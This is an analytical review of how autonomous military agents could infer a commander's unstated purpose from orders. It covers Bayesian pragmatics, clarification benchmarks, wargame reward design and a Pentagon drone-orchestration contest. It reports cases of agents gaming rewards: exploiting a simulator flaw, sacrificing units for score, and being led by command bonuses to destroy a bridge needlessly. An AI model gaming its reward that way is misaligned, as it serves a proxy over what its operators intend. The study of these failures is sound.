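The prior still matters. If the agent starts at 0.2 for D, perhaps because this commander has been taking down every bridge on the river, the phrase raises the probability of D only to 0.667. The agent would then destroy the bridge even though the commander had told it the reason for the order and that reason no longer applied. Most officers would find that hard to defend. This result follows from assuming that one in ten commanders with purpose B talks as if they had purpose D, so small percentages like this need as much care as large ones.

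### Where the percentages come from

The rational speech acts model derives such percentages from a theory of how people choose their words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers:

Literal listener: L0(purpose | words) ∝ P(purpose) × truth(words, purpose)

Speaker: S(words | purpose) ∝ exp(β × [log L0(purpose | words) − cost(words)])

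Pragmatic listener: L1(purpose | words) ∝ P(purpose) × S(words | purpose)

The literal listener only rules out whatever the words make false. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer, with a penalty for longer or more awkward phrases. The pragmatic listener then infers from the words the purpose that would have made a speaker choose them. β is again the rationality parameter, which linguists usually write as α.

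In the standard example, a speaker can use only one word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits the first two equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. With β at 1, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle.

In the bridge example, suppose "in order to stop the column" is true only under purpose D. The literal listener gives D a probability of 1 after hearing the phrase and 0.5 after the bare order. With β at 2 and no penalty for extra words, a commander with purpose D gives the two wordings weights of 1² and 0.5², and so adds the phrase 80 percent of the time. A commander with purpose B never adds it, because it would be false. The probability of D after the bare order is then 0.167, close to the 0.182 above.

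This result is sensitive to the settings. The bare order gives D a probability of 0.25 when β is 1 and 0.03 when β is 5. If the radio is busy and extra words carry a penalty of 0.69, a commander with purpose D adds the phrase only half the time, and the bare order gives D a probability of 0.333. Scontras and colleagues say that β has no direct theoretical interpretation and that modellers generally fit it to data. Fitting β for a weapon agent would mean collecting orders from commanders whose purposes somebody had recorded separately.

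The list of alternatives matters even more. Suppose a commander with purpose B could say "destroy the bridge so that nothing can use it this week". Both kinds of commander would then give their reason 80 percent of the time, and the bare order would leave the probability of D at 0.5. The order is the same in both versions, and only the modeller's list of alternatives has changed. Scontras and colleagues say the field has no settled practice for choosing the alternatives.

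### Inferring what people want from what they ask for

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of reasoning to infer a reward that an agent could apply to new situations. For example, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The customer probably cares about the airline, because they could have said "the expensive flight" instead. Someone who looked only at the flight might conclude that the customer likes high prices too.

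Their model assumes that people choose words for two reasons, to get the right action now and to describe what they want in general:

P(words | reward) = w × P_action(words | reward, options) + (1 − w) × P_reward(words | reward)

They set w at 0.5. In the bridge example, the action part carries no information while the column is coming, because both purposes require the same action. The agent can then learn only from the second part, which would contain a phrase like "in order to stop the column".

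The researchers paired online workers in a booking game. Only one player could see the reward function, which had eight weights for features such as price and carrier. That player told the other which of three flights to book. The second player earned points for choosing correctly in later rounds without asking for help. This produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, and the researchers tested their models on the 91 games with the highest scores. They measured how often the inferred reward identified the best flight in new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time.

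| Method | Best flight chosen in new sets |
|---|---|
| Infer the reward only from the flight requested | 52.8% |
| Infer it only from the words as a description | 57.8% |
| Combine the two | 59.1% |
| Know three of the eight weights perfectly | 60.2% |

Most of the useful information came from the words, and adding the requested flight improved the result by only 1.3 points. Words helped most early in a game. Later on, people tended to repeat the same strong preferences, while each new choice of flight gave information about all eight features. An agent with one order is in the position of a player after the first message, so the wording probably matters more for it than it did on average in these games.

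However, 59 percent is not much to rely on, particularly since the test games were those in which the players had understood each other best. Part of the problem was that the component that matched an utterance to a flight was right only 74 percent of the time. Skipping the rounds it got wrong improved the inferred rewards. The reward was also a weighted sum, which can't express purpose D.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports a more encouraging result from live interaction, where a "pragmatic" model came close to human performance. A neural network that learned to map utterances to rewards beat a literal model on the whole corpus but only tied with it when each played with individual people, so tests on recorded speech may not predict live performance.

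### Combining the order with what the commander does

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from their words and actions together. CLIPS defines a goal as a set of final states, which is close to how a commander describes an end state.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and that an instruction summarises part of it. For each possible goal, the system works out such a plan and computes how likely the person's actions would be under it. It then lists short commands that the person might draw from the plan, and a language model scores how likely the actual words are as a way of expressing each command. The posterior combines the two scores:

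P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

Finally, the assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain possible. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that they want three of each.

The researchers wrote 30 problems in a puzzle world of doors, keys and gems, and 25 in a simulated household. They also asked 100 people to judge the puzzle problems.

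| Method | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Same, household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested |
| People | 0.67 | Not tested |

In the puzzles, an average of 97 percent of the help CLIPS offered was correct, compared with 65 percent for the better of two assistants that took the instruction literally. The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4V was an early image-reading model and saw only the last frame of each problem.

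The bridge example reproduces the gain from combining evidence. Suppose the commander gives the bare order and later asks where the column is, a question that is four times as likely under D as under B. If the wording and the question are independent given the purpose, the question raises the posterior for D from 0.182 to 0.471. If the order also includes the phrase, the posterior reaches 0.970.

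But CLIPS's instructions mention only planned actions, never the reasons for them. While the column is coming, D and B lead to the same plan for the bridge, so the order would not help CLIPS infer which purpose the commander has. It would need evidence from the commander's other behaviour, or a speaker model that also includes reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify an error that a weapon agent could easily make. An assistant that treats its own behaviour as evidence can infer from its own inaction that the person must want something that needs no help. Similarly, an agent already on its way to the bridge could take its own progress as evidence that the commander wants the bridge destroyed. CLIPS avoids this error by updating only on what the person does.

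The system checks every possible goal, which works for four gems or a dozen household tasks but not for the end states of a large operation. It also can't ask questions, an ability left for future work.

### Commanders who are not choosing their words

This assumes that the speaker picks words to inform the listener. Some commanders may simply name the task, and an agent that infers meaning from what they leave out will be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a teacher or a teacher for a literal person.

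The bridge example can show all four combinations. Suppose the column has turned back. A teaching commander adds the phrase 80 percent of the time under D and never under B. A literal commander never adds it. Either commander has an 80 percent chance of asking where the column is under D and a 20 percent chance under B. The literal agent takes the phrase at face value but ignores its absence, while the other agent assumes that every commander is a teacher. The figures average over the two purposes.

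| Commander | Agent assumes | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0.960 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.892 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.860 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.800 |

The last row is the worst because the agent treats silence as such strong evidence for B that even the question about the column can't outweigh it, so the agent destroys the bridge every time.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, under two conditions. The robot must respond as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and switching from literal behaviour to teaching must not lower the payoff when the robot assumes literal behaviour. Under these conditions, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is behaving literally.

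They tested the claim on an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and they received the learner's points as a bonus. The robot had to infer the reward function from the moves.

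As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the teaching robot even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. One reason seems to be that people vary. The teaching model fit only 70 percent of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 90 percent of the others. In simulations, this variation lowered the teaching robot's accuracy by about ten points, which does not explain the whole result.

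Assuming a mixture of people is one remedy, but it may not improve the inferences. If half of all commanders never gave reasons, and the rest followed the original 80 and 10 percent, the probability of D given a bare order would be 0.387 instead of 0.182. When Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixture that predicted people's moves much better, its guesses about the reward did not improve. A model can predict more accurately by getting the frequency of unambiguous signals right, without getting better at interpreting the ambiguous signals that the robot needs help with.

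The experiment is a good reason to treat the two halves of the opening calculation differently, even though it used movements on a grid rather than speech and the language studies above mostly favour pragmatic models. A stated reason is fairly safe evidence under either assumption about the commander, but the lack of one is evidence only if this commander normally gives reasons, which somebody can check from past orders.

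### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can take part in this process in several ways, and they differ in what happens to the doubt about the purpose.

| Job | Output | What happens to the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Score the order under each purpose | A likelihood for every purpose on a list | It is kept, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior |
| Propose candidate purposes | The list itself | It is kept among the candidates, but a purpose missing from the list gets zero probability |
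| Write reward code | Usually one reward function | It is lost when the model chooses a reading |

CLIPS uses base language models for scoring, which have had no further training to follow instructions, because they spread their probabilities more widely. This kind of scorer needs no hand-written table of phrases, so it can handle orders that nobody anticipated. But its likelihoods reflect how people write in its training text, which may differ from how a particular brigade talks.

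Proposing purposes would help because CLIPS can only check goals on a fixed list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar for commands, where a language model offers likely candidates and Bayesian inference weighs them. In the bridge example, a model might add a purpose the designer had missed, such as denying the enemy a supply route next month. The designer would still have to say what each outcome is worth under that purpose.

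The most direct way to turn an order into something an agent can train on is to have a model write reward code. Given only "destroy the bridge", the model might return the "bridge down" proxy, but if the order includes its reason, it might return the "no crossing" proxy instead. Either function can run in a simulator immediately, but neither records that the order could have been read another way.

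A developer could ask the language model for the code many times and count how many programs reward each outcome. These counts would reflect the kinds of code the model tends to write as well as its inference about the commander's purpose, so if 14 of 20 programs rewarded a destroyed bridge, the probability of B would not necessarily be 0.7. It would be safer to treat the code as a proxy reward in inverse reward design, with the language model replacing the human designer. The method would then need an estimate of β for the model and a simulator that includes a column turning back.

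### When the agent should ask

If the wording leaves real doubt, the agent can ask the commander. In the bridge example, with the column gone and the probability of D at p, the agent's best choice without asking is worth the larger of p and 1 − 0.4p. A truthful answer would let it choose correctly every time, which is worth 1. Asking therefore gains 0.2 at p = 0.5, 0.111 after the phrase and 0.073 after the bare order. The gain peaks at 0.286 when p is 0.71 and the two actions are equally good.

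If interrupting the commander carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask in the first two cases but not after the bare order. This makes misreading silence more serious, because if the commander has purpose D but never explains it, the agent will infer the wrong purpose and won't ask about it.

Researchers have recently measured whether language models ask when a task leaves something out, mostly in office and programming work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that models could otherwise do and gave the models a tool for questioning a simulated user. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original in at least one of three tries. It solved 47 percent of the incomplete versions when it could not ask questions and 78 percent when it could.

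The models differed greatly in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs on those tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 percent. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never did. These are late-2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

When the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. An order such as "Destroy the bridge" also has no visible gap. The researchers then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the second instruction, the number of questions fell from 266 to 124, and the improvement from having the tool fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. A commander is busy during an operation,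 so an agent with a similar instruction would probably ask fewer questions just when events were changing fastest.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They ran the models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) on 48 tasks, each in seven versions, totaling 20,160 runs. They separately scored whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it respected the intended constraints, including those the instructions no longer mentioned.

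| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Respected constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row partly reflects the study's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has given it. Agents could have asked about missing information but rarely did. To estimate how much asking helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the results of runs in which agents asked questions with results from runs with complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. In the bridge example, the missing constraint is to preserve the local population's access across the river. An agent that didn't know about it would finish the job and have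 no obvious reason to ask.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. One of the four harnesses had a question rate of 26.6 percent across the incomplete versions, while the others had rates between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. A developer who wants to measure a model's willingness to ask therefore has to test it in the software that will run it.

Higher stakes may not make agents much more careful either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the clarity of instructions for maintaining software systems, using 69 families of tasks drawn from real incidents. Unclear references to a system were the main reason agents acted on the wrong one, while cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect. In terms of the bridge calculation, the agents seem to have given too little weight to the harm a mistake would do.

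Telling a model to ask is unlikely to solve this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers instead train models with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other depends on whether the query was ambiguous. Timing also matters, because a weapon agent's question is useless if it comes after the demolition. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) records how far through a task an agent asks its first question.

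A military simulation could supply what this training needs, because the scenario's author can write down the commander's purpose and check the agent's question against it. But the author would also have to label the order as ambiguous, and someone who has pictured only the case where the column arrives would think "Destroy the bridge" is clear.

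## What happened when orders were used to reward agents in wargames?

Researchers have trained wargame agents to follow commands and priorities given in words, and the agents did learn from them. But in each case somebody had already decided what the words meant and written rules or rewards to match. Researchers in another study inferred goals from people's descriptions of their strategies but did not train an agent on those goals. None of these researchers both inferred a purpose that the speaker had left out and rewarded an agent for serving it.

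The studies differ in where the reward came from and in what the researchers measured. The measurements matter because an agent can score well in a wargame without serving the commander's purpose, just as the bridge agent does well as long as the column keeps coming.

### Rewards set by hand

The usual method does not use the order's wording. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes "artificial commanders" that the US Army Research Laboratory trained for a brigade-size scenario called TigerClaw. The researchers built the scenario in both the video game StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator, and wrote the reward by hand each time.

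In OpSim, the agent lost one point for each friendly unit destroyed and gained one for each enemy unit destroyed, with half a point for damage. At every step, it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre left to its destination. These numbers set an exchange rate between outcomes. For example, the agent lost one point for spending ten steps ten kilometres from its destination, the same as for losing a friendly unit. The designer has to choose such a rate to write the reward, since a commander would hardly ever include one in an order.

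In the StarCraft II version, the agent gained ten points for crossing a dry riverbed and lost ten for going back. Without the deduction, it could have collected points by going back and forth. The score did not account for the reason for crossing, so the agent would have earned the points even if events had made the crossing useless.

The researchers measured total reward and losses in StarCraft II, and losses on both sides in OpSim. After 212,000 simulated battles, the OpSim agent lost an average of 0.4 units in 100 test runs, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4. In StarCraft II, the agent scored slightly higher than a human player who fought ten battles. The OpSim reward already penalised losses, so the low losses mainly show that the training worked and are weak evidence that the reward was the right one.

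Goecks and colleagues did not infer a purpose from the scenario's orders. They write that designers could add reward components based on the commander's intent, but they don't report doing so. They found two problems that a better statement of intent might have helped with. In early experiments, an agent exploited a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. Trained agents would also sacrifice units for a higher final reward. The researchers penalised losses to discourage this, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. A commander who states priorities, such as how much risk to accept, tells subordinates how to strike that balance.

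### Extra reward for carrying out a command

Two years earlier, the same laboratory had tried to get part of the reward from language. It used BuildMarines, a StarCraft II practice game in which the player must produce as many marines as possible in a fixed time. The player first has to build supply depots and barracks, but the game gives points only for finished marines. An agent that starts by acting at random seldom produces one, so it has little to learn from.

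A common remedy is reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for useful intermediate steps. Normally a programmer has to write code that recognises each step. The researchers wanted to let people who can't program specify the steps in words instead.

For this they needed a detector that could tell when the agent had carried out a command. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, trained a neural network that converts a game state into a list of 256 numbers and a command into another list of the same length. Such lists are called embeddings, and the distance between two of them can serve as a measure of how well they match. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, the training minimised the average of

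(distance between state and command − y)²

where y is 0 if the state satisfies the command and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The researchers counted a command as satisfied when the distance was below 0.5.

To get training examples, the researchers had a random agent play the game and used hand-written rules to label the states it reached. One rule counted the pixels that belonged to supply depots and marked "build a supply depot" as done if the number rose. This gave 10,000 matching examples for each of five commands. They added 50,000 mismatched pairs and 50,000 states that satisfied none of the commands.

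The detector was right on 95.6 percent of the examples it had trained on and 80.4 percent of those held back for testing. The test result is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that always answered "no match" would have been right about 67 percent of the time if the test examples had the same mix as the whole set. The detector sometimes confused building barracks with building a supply depot, which look much alike in the game.

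The researchers did not train an agent until a second paper, *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019), in which the agent received the five commands as an ordered list. Whenever the detector classified the current command as satisfied, the agent got extra reward and moved on to the next command. The agent also still received the game's own reward for each marine.

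Waytowich and colleagues compared this agent with one that got no extra reward and one that got extra reward from the hand-written rules. They measured how many marines each agent produced per game over 90 million steps of training.

| Source of the extra reward | Marines per game |
|---|---|
| None | About 5 by the end |
| Hand-written rules | About 30 to 35 from early on |
| Commands in the original wording | About 25 to 30 early on, and the most of any agent after about 70 million steps |
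| Commands in a new wording | About 25 to 30 |

Extra reward for intermediate steps clearly helped, but it is less clear that language was better than hand-written rules. The language agent also received embeddings of the command and the game state as inputs, while the agent trained on the rules received nothing equivalent. These inputs could explain why the language agent eventually did better. The detector also learned from labels that the same rules produced, so it contained no new information about what counted as success.

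Using language allowed more flexible wording of the commands. The researchers trained another agent with five new commands that the detector had not seen, and the agent still learned the task. The test was fairly easy because each new command changed little more than the verb, for example by replacing "build" with "construct". Even so, "choose a worker unit" fell in an ambiguous region between the groups of game states. The researchers did not try a command that named the purpose of a step, such as "make room for more units" for building a supply depot.

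This work also did not infer an unstated purpose. The commands specified steps, and the game's own reward already covered their purpose, which was to produce more marines. Following the steps could hardly conflict with that purpose in BuildMarines, because the agent can't train marines without barracks.

Suppose the simulator in the bridge example rewards the agent for what a commander with purpose D (stop this column) cares about, and adds a bonus for carrying out the order "destroy the bridge". Once the column has turned back, the agent earns 0.6 plus the bonus for destroying the bridge, and 1 for sparing it. With any bonus above 0.4, the agent will learn to destroy the bridge needlessly, even though the rest of its reward is correct.

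Smaller bonuses can have the same effect when more commands follow, because the agent moves on to the next command only after completing the current one. If the order contains three commands with a bonus of 0.2 each, an agent that destroys the bridge and completes the other two commands earns 1.2, while one that spares the bridge earns 1 and gets no bonuses. To avoid this, the bonus would have to lapse when a command stopped serving its purpose, but the detector can't detect that because it only compares the game state with the command.

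### One reward for each priority

A priority is closer to a purpose than a command is, because it doesn't specify the steps. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, let an operator give priorities to an agent in a battle simulation. The researchers came from Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces, including the Army's headquarters. Their simulation, ReLeGSim, is a turn-based game in which a player leads up to ten companies. The attacker must take an area, and the defender must hold it until the game ends.

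In ReLeGSim, the operator might tell the agent to attack as quickly as possible or to keep its own losses as low as possible. Goecks and colleagues had to fix this trade-off in advance with a penalty, but the operator in ReLeGSim can change it while the agent is running, without retraining.

The agent's network receives the text of the priority along with the map and information about the units. The text is an array of ten positions with 75 possible values each, which suggests short phrases from a small vocabulary. In early trials, the researchers found that a large vocabulary with many unused words made training very slow. They cut the language the agent uses for its own commands to 22 symbols, ten of them digits, and they describe the limited vocabulary as an open problem.

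They created a separate reward for each priority. If several priorities apply at once, the agent's reward is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × reward for priority 1 + w₂ × reward for priority 2 + …

The researchers first trained the agent with a fixed objective and some additional rewards to help it learn. Later, they drew priorities at random, so a single policy had to learn to respond to each of them. Their server could complete a training run of a billion simulation steps within seven days.

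The main measurement was how often the agent won. An agent trained with three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained with a single priority, but it did better later. Möbius and colleagues attribute the later gain to exploration, since an agent with varying goals tries a wider range of strategies. This is plausible, but they report the result only as two curves, with no averages over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the gain was.

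Winning is also a poor measure of whether the agent followed the operator's priority. The researchers say that keeping losses low is usually the better strategy, so an agent that always did this, whatever the operator asked, might win more often than one that attacked quickly when told to. The paper does show a single policy moving its companies differently under the two priorities, but it doesn't report how often the agent complied or how much its speed and losses changed when the operator switched priorities.

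Each phrase selects a reward that somebody has already written, and the agent has learned to associate the phrase with the behaviour that reward favours. Möbius and colleagues overstate this when they write that the text input allows the agent to "fully comprehend the intent of the operator's instructions". In terms of Bayes' rule, the phrase gives its reward a probability of 1 and all others 0, so later evidence can't change the agent's reading.

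In the bridge example, a designer could offer two priorities, "bridge down" and "no crossing", each with its own reward. If an operator with purpose D chose "no crossing", the agent would behave correctly when the column turned back, provided that it leaves the bridge alone when destroying it earns nothing extra. When designers have written a reward for a purpose that commanders know they have, letting the commanders choose it from a list is simpler and safer than having an agent guess.

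Having the operator choose the purpose fails if they pick "bridge down" merely because brigade's order used those words. The agent would then destroy the bridge in any circumstances. The operator also can't choose a purpose that the designers left out, such as keeping the river crossable for local people.

The weighted sum could represent uncertainty about the order's purpose. If the two weights were the posterior probabilities of D and B (have the bridge down regardless), the agent would maximise the expected value of its actions. It would then spare the bridge whenever the probability of D was above 0.71. The designers would still have to write a reward for each purpose and an observation model to calculate the weights.

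In ReLeGSim, two equal weights mean that the operator wants both things, whereas in a posterior they would mean that the operator wants one of the two and the agent is uncertain which. The best action may be the same in either case, but asking the operator which one they want would be useful only in the second. A developer who reuses the formula would have to record which meaning applies, or the agent could treat its own uncertainty as an instruction to compromise.

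For now, the operator has to notice that a priority no longer fits and change it. In a demonstration with drones, the operator could also take over a single drone while the agent continued the mission with the others. Both features are useful for control, but they depend on the operator being in contact and paying attention.

### Goals inferred from a description

The study that comes closest to inferring a purpose from ordinary language used the board game Risk. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022; conference version 2023) defines commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues wanted to infer both from a player's description of a strategy, so that an agent could later follow the strategy without constant instructions.

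The researchers collected 1,053 examples from 230 people online. Each participant saw a map on which two opponents had already placed their troops, and then placed 14 troops of their own. They rated six possible goals, such as occupying as many countries as possible, from −100 to 100 by how well each fitted their strategy. They also selected up to eight constraints, such as having no troops on a particular continent. Finally, they described their strategy in at least 200 characters. The descriptions averaged 99 words, much longer than the commands in the StarCraft II work.

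The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model with 125 million parameters, to infer the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements. They divided the rating scale into five equal bands, and the model chose one for each goal. For comparison, they gave the same task to 114 other people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The test used 30 examples that RoBERTa had not seen in training.

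| Reader | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model did significantly better than both people and ChatGPT on both measures. But choosing bands at random would give 1.2 correct goals on average, so none of the goal scores is very high. The constraint scores may also overstate how well all three did, because most participants left some of the eight places empty. In describing their training method, the researchers count a prediction as correct when it leaves an empty place empty. If they scored the test the same way, a program that left all eight places empty would get about 2.4.

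Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that participants interpreted the rating scale differently, so two people with the same goal could have given it different numbers. The low human score therefore does not necessarily mean that people misunderstood the strategies. The model had about a thousand examples showing how people typically used the scale, while the human readers had a tutorial with one worked example and ChatGPT had one example. The comparison thus measures familiarity with the scale as well as understanding of the strategy. The version of ChatGPT tested, GPT-3.5, is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how current language models would perform.

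The researchers did not train an agent on the output, so the study produced no reward or behaviour to evaluate. Its scores don't measure how well an agent would have served the player's goals. The model got 46 percent of the goals right. If its errors were independent, it would get all six right for only about one description in a hundred. The score counts a neighbouring band as just as wrong as the opposite end of the scale, but some errors would matter far more than others in a reward. The reward might still be usable if the model often confused "important" with "very important", but not if it sometimes reversed a goal.

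Tambwekar and colleagues built a Risk simulator for the missing step and proposed a way to do it. The agent would maximise the goals but consider only policies that satisfied the constraints. This separation would suit the bridge example, because a constraint to preserve the local population's access would hold however valuable the other goals were. But a single misread constraint could rule out the policy the player wanted.

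The study inferred unstated purposes only in a limited sense. The model had to estimate ratings that a description might not give directly, but participants chose their goals and constraints before writing the description, and the instructions encouraged them to mention these. The researchers acknowledge that this may have led people to use the same terms. If a description mentioned a goal that the participant had not listed, the researchers added it to the list, and they made the opposite correction as well. These corrections make sense for training a translator, but they remove examples of people who wanted something they didn't mention, and an agent needs those examples to learn to tell D from B.

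The six goals also mostly describe ways to play, such as keeping troops together or fighting one opponent at a time. They don't include the end state, which is winning for every player. The situation on the board did not change between the description and the test. In Shattuck's study, by contrast, officers had to apply their commander's intent to events that the order had not covered, and they recovered it in about a third of cases.

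Two features of the Risk model would still be useful for weapon agents. It produces a probability for each band, so a developer could pass its uncertainty on to the agent instead of only its best guess. It also made some use of the player's actions. When the researchers removed the troop placements from the input of their best constraint model, its cross-validation accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.3 percent. CLIPS benefited much more from combining words with actions, but in its tests it received a person's moves over time, while the Risk model received only a single placement.

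### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon has since started to pay for software meant to translate a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions that a fleet of autonomous vehicles can carry out. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest for this software, with prizes of up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the contest on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and accepted entries until 25 January. Each round is harder than the last, and companies that fail a round drop out.

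Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that commanders should be able to use plain language to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Effects and priorities are close to the purpose of an order, so this goal goes beyond passing on tasks. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

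Other accounts suggest a more modest role for the orchestrator. Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as an AI mediator that turns plain-English instructions into detailed, machine-readable commands. A Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, quotes an example from the Pentagon, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where USV stands for unmanned surface vessel. On Holder's scale of intent behaviour, this is a basic command. The software has to identify the vessels and work out their routes, but it doesn't need to infer the purpose of the move.

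According to the same report, at least two of the selected entries included an open-source model from OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the drones. Some of the people Bloomberg interviewed said it was important to limit generative AI to translation. These are anonymous accounts from an early stage of the contest, and OpenAI had not yet settled its arrangements with the companies involved.

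A language model limited to translation can't control the vehicles directly, but its translation may still determine what an order means. Suppose it receives "destroy the bridge" when purposes D and B are equally likely, and passes on a command equivalent to "bridge down". If the commander then asks over the radio where the column is, the question can't change the decision to sparing the bridge, as it did in the original calculation, because the software that controls the vehicles has received only a command and has no second purpose to make more probable.

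The machine-readable format would therefore need a place for the purpose as well as the task, and preferably for more than one possible purpose. Otherwise, the translation could lose a purpose the commander had stated. For example, "destroy the bridge to stop the column" would produce the same instruction as "destroy the bridge".

The published criteria don't seem to test this. ExecutiveGov later reported that evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could work with different kinds of unmanned vehicles. Asking the operator about the purpose of an order adds to that workload, at least briefly, so a system that guessed could do better on workload alone than one that asked. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends, and they may show whether evaluators also considered how well the entries understood an order.

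These public accounts don't show any company training an agent on an inferred purpose. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement specifies what the orchestrator should do for its operator, but it leaves the method to the companies and doesn't mention rewards or reinforcement learning. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence about the entries, because the companies have published little about their designs. They could meet the published requirements without writing a reward, by using a language model for translation and conventional planning software for the vehicles.

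The contest could add Shattuck's method to its live trials to test whether a system has inferred the purpose of an order. The situation would change after the order was given, and evaluators would score whether the system carried on, adapted or asked the operator.

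## What does a commander's feedback add to the order?

Feedback lets a commander judge situations the order doesn't cover. Given the order "Destroy the bridge", the agent considers purpose D (stop this column) and purpose B (have the bridge down regardless) equally likely, because both call for the same action while the column is coming. If the column turns back in a simulation and the commander says which result they prefer, that one answer can remove most of the doubt. But the agent also needs a good model of how commanders judge outcomes, and experiments with real people suggest that this is hard to build.

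### One formula for several kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice. A person picks one option from a set, and is more likely to pick an option that stands for better behaviour by the robot. This gives the observation model

P(choice | objective) = exp(β × V(choice)) / sum of exp(β × V(option)) over all the options

V is the value, under the objective, of the behaviour an option stands for, and β is the rationality parameter. Inverse reward design uses the same formula, but its options are the rewards a designer could have written. According to Jeon and colleagues, the rational speech acts model is also equivalent to this formula. An order, a hand-written reward and a verdict can therefore be combined in one calculation.

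To apply the formula to a new kind of feedback, a developer has to specify what the person could have chosen and what behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | The commander's options | Behaviour the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two simulated runs | The runs themselves |
| Approval or disapproval | Approve or disapprove | The agent's run, or the run the commander expected |
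| Correction | Every change the commander could have made | The agent's run with that change |
| After-action comment | Everything the commander could have said | All the runs that fit the remark |

Comparisons are the easiest feedback to model because both options are on the screen. With corrections and comments, the developer has to guess what else the commander might have done, just as they have to guess how else an order might have been worded.

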